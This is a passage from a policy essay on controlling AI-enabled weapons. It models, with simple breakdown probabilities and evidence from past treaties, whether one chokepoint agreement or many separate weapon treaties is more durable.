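Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this promise. The promise also doesn't define a major operation or specify how much a person must do. The clearest result of the talks so far is therefore an informal rule about one use of AI, which is closer to a weapon-specific agreement than to control of a chokepoint.

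The next formal dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before their trade truce expires.

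## How the number of agreements affects the risk of breakdown

If ten weapons are covered by ten separate treaties, each treaty can break down because governments quarrel, cheat or leave. A single chokepoint control covering the same weapons can fail only once, but that failure would leave all ten uncontrolled. No published study appears to compare these effects, so the model below is original. It is an illustration and cannot predict how long a real agreement will last.

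### One control compared with ten

The annual breakdown risk, *h*, is the probability that a control still in force at the start of a year breaks down during that year. If *n* controls have the same risk and fail independently of one another, the chance that none fails in *T* years is:

(1 − *h*)^(*nT*)

If each control or treaty has a 3% risk of breaking down each year, one control has a 74% chance of lasting ten years (0.97^10). The chance that ten treaties all last that long is 5% (0.97^100). But each treaty still has a 74% chance, so on average 7.4 of the ten survive.

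| After ten years | One control covering ten weapons | Ten separate treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten weapons are still controlled | 74% | 5% |
| Average share of weapons still controlled | 74% | 74% |
| Chance that more than half are uncontrolled | 26% | 2.5% |
| Chance that all ten are uncontrolled | 26% | Less than 1 in 600,000 |

Which strategy is better depends on the harm. If any one uncontrolled weapon would be disastrous, as an engineered virus might be, governments need to control all of them, and the single control is far better. If each weapon adds a similar amount of harm, as several new kinds of drone might, the average number of uncontrolled weapons is what matters, and the strategies are equal. If a country could cope with two or three uncontrolled weapons but not with ten, separate treaties are better because they rarely all fail.

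The argument for fewer agreements also depends on several of the weapons being disastrous. If only one of the ten is, and governments know which, the other nine treaties could break down without causing a disaster. The treaty covering the disastrous weapon has the same 74% chance of surviving as the chokepoint control.

### How risky a chokepoint can be

The 3% is an assumption, though the history of American and Russian nuclear treaties gives it some support. Five treaties limited missile defences, intermediate-range missiles or long-range weapons after the Cold War: the ABM and INF treaties, START I, SORT (the 2002 agreement on deployed warheads) and New START. START I took effect in 1994, SORT in 2003 and New START in 2011, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The five were in force for about 99 years in total, counting from the start of each treaty. Three of them (ABM,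 INF and New START) broke down, a rate of about 3% a year, though three cases are too few for a precise figure.

Treaties with many members may be less likely to break down. Schmidt's data cover 244 multilateral security treaties between 1945 and 2010, and only nine of them had a member leave while others stayed. But that count leaves out cheating and suspensions, and one member's exit is not always a breakdown.

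A chokepoint agreement is probably more likely to break down than a narrow ban. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation on treaty withdrawal, finds that states are more likely to leave treaties that set precise rules or delegate authority. A cap on AI training would probably do both, since it would set a numerical limit and rely on an inspectorate. Procedures for settling disputes may lower the risk. Legal form also matters, at least in the United States. Nyarko found in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* that agreements that went through the Senate as treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, which do not go through the Senate.

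If the aim is that nothing fails over ten years, one chokepoint control with a 26% annual risk of breakdown does as well as ten treaties with a 3% annual risk each. In both cases, the chance that nothing fails is about 5% (0.74^10). But after ten years the chokepoint control would have a 5% chance of controlling anything, while the treaties would still cover 74% of the weapons on average. Judged by average coverage, the chokepoint control does worse if its annual risk exceeds 3%.

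### Whether chokepoints back each other up

Supporters of chokepoint control usually want several controls, for example on materials (including chips), model weights and covert programmes. If each control has a 3% annual risk of failure and all three must hold, the chance of ten years without a failure is 40% (0.97^30). If any one of them is enough to stop a weapon, the chance that at least one lasts the ten years is 98%, though neither figure fits every weapon.

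Control of nuclear materials backs up the security of model weights, because a group that steals an AI model and uses it to design a bomb still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But safeguards at declared plants and the search for secret ones block two different routes to that material, and a state needs only one. Both controls must therefore hold, and the chance that both do so for ten years is 54%.

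A cyberweapon needs no special material. A state could obtain an AI that can design one by training a model on smuggled chips or by stealing a finished model, so controls on chips and weights must both hold. The search for covert programmes is a partial backup against smuggling, since a large data centre is hard to hide, but it would probably miss a stolen model running on a few chips. If the weights must stay secure and either chip controls or the search is enough to stop training on smuggled chips, the chance of success is 69%, slightly lower than with one control that covers everything.

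Backups also help less when one event can disable several of them. When Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors in 2025, the inspectors lost track of its declared uranium and became less likely to find a hidden plant.

### Weapons that arrive during negotiations

In the model so far, every agreement already exists. Suppose instead that one new weapon appears each year and that a treaty takes eight years from the first talks to entry into force. Even if diplomats start immediately and always succeed, about eight weapons will be unregulated at any time. With three new weapons a year, the backlog is about 24.

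Eight years is plausible, but real treaties vary greatly. The convention against anti-personnel mines took fourteen months from Canada's invitation to signature. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, took much longer. A Canadian official, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, dated the first discussions to 2000–2002 and the intensive negotiations to 2012–13, with about ten years of other work in between. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*

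Ratification alone can take up much of the time available. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 21 agreements on subjects other than intellectual property, which took a median of 1.9 years and a mean of 3.4 years to come into force after adoption.

Having more parties tends to slow the talks. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months in the round that began in 1986. The next round had lasted more than a decade with no end in sight when Moser and Rose examined the problem in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* The length of security talks also seems to depend on who starts them. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, studied 168 negotiations and found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal,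 talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. But states may hand the hardest security problems to such organisations, which would produce the same pattern.

The backlog could also be much larger than eight. If governments had enough experts for only five negotiations at a time, they would finish five treaties every eight years while eight new weapons appeared, so the backlog would keep growing.

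Treaties with an end date may be quicker to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements, bargaining took twice as long when the agreement had no fixed duration. Cutting the talks from eight years to four would halve the backlog, but the treaties would then need renewing. If each lasted ten years, diplomats would eventually have to negotiate one renewal and one new treaty every year.

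A chokepoint agreement also takes time to negotiate, and it controls nothing until it comes into force. The delays can be compared in weapon-years, where one weapon-year is one weapon left uncontrolled for one year. If one new weapon appeared each year and each needed a separate treaty that took eight years, the delays would total 128 weapon-years over twenty years. A chokepoint agreement that also took eight years would reduce the total to 32, because it would cover later weapons as soon as they appeared. It could take 16 years and still do no worse than the treaties. The proposed ban on producing fissile material for weapons has been stalled for more than thirty years, so it would do worse than the treaties in this comparison.

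This calculation favours chokepoints in two ways. It assumes that a chokepoint agreement will control weapons invented before it came into force, which is true of warheads that need plutonium but may not be true of weapons that AI has already designed. It also ignores treaties that cover a whole class of weapons. A new nerve agent would not need a new treaty, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans it.

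### Shocks that hit many agreements at once

The least realistic assumption in the model is that agreements fail independently. Time reports that arms control agreements have collapsed faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended New START and left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and five of its neighbours left the mine convention. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military research centre, argues that Russia's exit from the conventional forces treaty and the two exits from Open Skies together eroded a single system of restraint. RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) similarly describes the end of New START as the loss of another pillar of the post-Cold War order.

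Shared shocks are easy to add to the model. Keep each treaty's total annual risk at about 3%, but let some of it come from a crisis that ends all ten treaties together:

| Source of the annual risk | All ten treaties last ten years | All ten fail within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% from separate causes | 5% | Less than 1 in 600,000 |
| 1% shared, 2% separate | 12% | 10% |
| 2% shared, 1% separate | 30% | 18% |
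| 3% shared | 74% | 26% |

The average number of surviving treaties hardly changes, but the ten treaties become more likely to survive or collapse together. If poor relations between the great powers cause most breakdowns, the number of agreements matters less than the first calculation suggested, and having separate treaties offers little protection against losing them all.

Governments can also link legally separate agreements. Russia used New START, a treaty about missiles, as a bargaining tool in a war fought mostly with other weapons. It suspended the treaty partly to discourage American aid to Ukraine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*, though it kept to the treaty's limits on weapons.

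### Putting several weapons in one deal

Economists have studied a similar choice in trade agreements. Countries can link issues in one deal, which a member must accept or leave as a whole, or "ringfence" them in separate deals. A chokepoint agreement works like a linked deal because a state cannot regain unrestricted access to chips for drones while still accepting limits on chips for cyberweapons.

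*Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (Long, Richardson and Stähler, 2019) models two countries and two issues. After signing, each country learns privately whether each issue has turned out well or badly for it. Suppose each issue has an 80% chance of turning out well for each country. Under separate deals, a country leaves any deal that turns out badly for it, so each deal has a 64% chance of surviving, the chance that both countries do well from it. Under a linked deal, if a good outcome outweighs a bad one, a country leaves only when both issues turn out badly for it, so the deal has a 92% chance of surviving.

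Lasting longer does not always make the linked deal better. If a bad outcome costs 2, each country can expect to gain 14.6 from linking the issues and 12.8 from keeping them separate. If it costs 8, the linked deal is worth only 12.3, because countries stay in it despite heavy losses. In general, Long and colleagues show that linking is better only if a good outcome on either issue outweighs a bad one on the other and:

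*q*(*G*₁ + *G*₂) + (2 − *q*)(*B*₁ + *B*₂) > 0

Here *q* is the chance of a good outcome, *G* is the value of each good outcome, and *B*, a negative number, is the value of each bad one. Linking also works best when the issues have similar chances of success. A limit on drones armies badly want would therefore be a poor addition to a stable ban on biological weapons.

Stähler and Vaaßen (2025) found in *Take one or more at a time?* that shocks affecting both countries alike make separate deals relatively more attractive. This is probably because linking them is useful when one country wants to leave and the other wants to stay. If a new technology makes a limit bad for both, there is no reason to hold either to it.

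Linking can also discourage cheating. Suppose a country would gain 4 by cheating on a warhead treaty but lose 10 when the treaty collapsed, and would gain 5 by cheating on a cyberweapons treaty but lose only 3. A separate cyberweapons treaty would fail. If cheating on either treaty ended both, the country would gain at most 9 and lose 13, so it would have reason to keep both. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* calls this reallocating "slack enforcement power". It finds that linking encourages cheating when the issues are complements, meaning that each agreement is worth more if the other is in force, because a country that had already lost one agreement would have less to lose from the end of the other.

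Some evidence suggests that linking issues helps countries reach agreement in the first place. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) found that offers to link trade with security made European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945 more likely to succeed. But those governments wanted to be allies, and rivals may be less willing to let a dispute over one weapon endanger their other agreements.

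Linked negotiations are also more complicated. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022) describes an argument by Horn and Mavroidis that if two agreements each have four possible combinations of strategies, a linked deal has sixteen. By the same reasoning, a package covering ten weapons would have more than a million combinations. A chokepoint agreement avoids most of this complexity because negotiators bargain over the input rather than each weapon.

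### One institution or several

The institutions that run agreements can also fail. Cihon and colleagues compared one central body for AI with a patchwork of overlapping ones. That choice differs slightly from the one between chokepoints and treaties, since one body could run several weapons treaties and several bodies could guard one input, but many of the same considerations apply. A central body puts many issues in "a single basket", so its failure would do more damage. That failure could also discredit later proposals, and a central body that survived without working could block something better. A patchwork fails in the same way only if all its parts stop working at once.

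When institutions overlap, one treaty can create problems for another. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. Separate weapons treaties could similarly lead armies to replace a banned weapon with a worse one that no treaty covers. Poorer countries may also struggle to send experts to every meeting.

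Separate treaties make it easier to bring in powerful states. Cihon and colleagues cite a proposal to divide the rules on military AI into several treaties, on subjects such as testing standards and limits on use. A state that would reject the whole package might accept one or two parts. They also suggest ways to make a central body less brittle, including regular renegotiation, expiry dates and a design that lets members add new parts later.

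### Trust between agreements

The order in which states make agreements can also affect the risk. Scharre and Lamberth think one successful treaty makes the next more likely. If they are right, a few small agreements could do more than limit the weapons they cover, because they would give rivals practice in reporting, inspecting and settling disputes. Rivals that began with a single demanding chokepoint agreement would not have this experience.

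Failures can reduce trust in the same way. Schmidt estimates that an exit from a treaty cuts later cooperation by 7.9%. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means that over seven years the members join the departing state's other treaties about 339 times instead of 368. Arms control may be especially exposed, because exits from security treaties also affect cooperation on other subjects, although the data contain few such exits.

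A state's withdrawal can strengthen the treaty it leaves. Schmidt (2024), in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, argues that the remaining members adopt reforms to keep cooperating, even as the damaged relations hinder negotiations elsewhere. Organisations can also be resilient. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that one in six withdrawals is followed by the organisation's death, but that the departure of a regional power can prompt reforms that help the organisation survive. In the version published in 2024, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawal and death are generally linked, because most organisations can manage without any one member.

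These findings suggest that the risks of failure across ten treaties are partly linked, but that one failure does not necessarily cause the others. When a state leaves a treaty, new agreements with that state become somewhat harder to reach, which is more damaging for a strategy that needs a new agreement for every weapon.

### Controls that weaken or strengthen with age

A control's annual risk of breakdown may also change over time. Chip controls are likely to weaken as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. If a control's annual risk is 3% in the first year and rises by three percentage points each year, reaching 30% in the tenth, its chance of lasting ten years is 16%, compared with 74% if the risk stayed at 3%.

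A ban may instead grow stronger as armies stop planning to use the weapon and companies stop making it. If each treaty's annual risk of breakdown starts at 3% and falls by a tenth every year, its chance of lasting ten years rises to 82%. The chance that ten such treaties all last that long is 14%. That almost matches the weakening chokepoint control on the measure where that control does best, and the treaties would cover five times as many weapons on average.

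However, real treaties do not reliably get safer with age. The mine convention went 26 years without losing a member, then lost five in two months. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept almost all its members, but its May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus document, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT After New York*.
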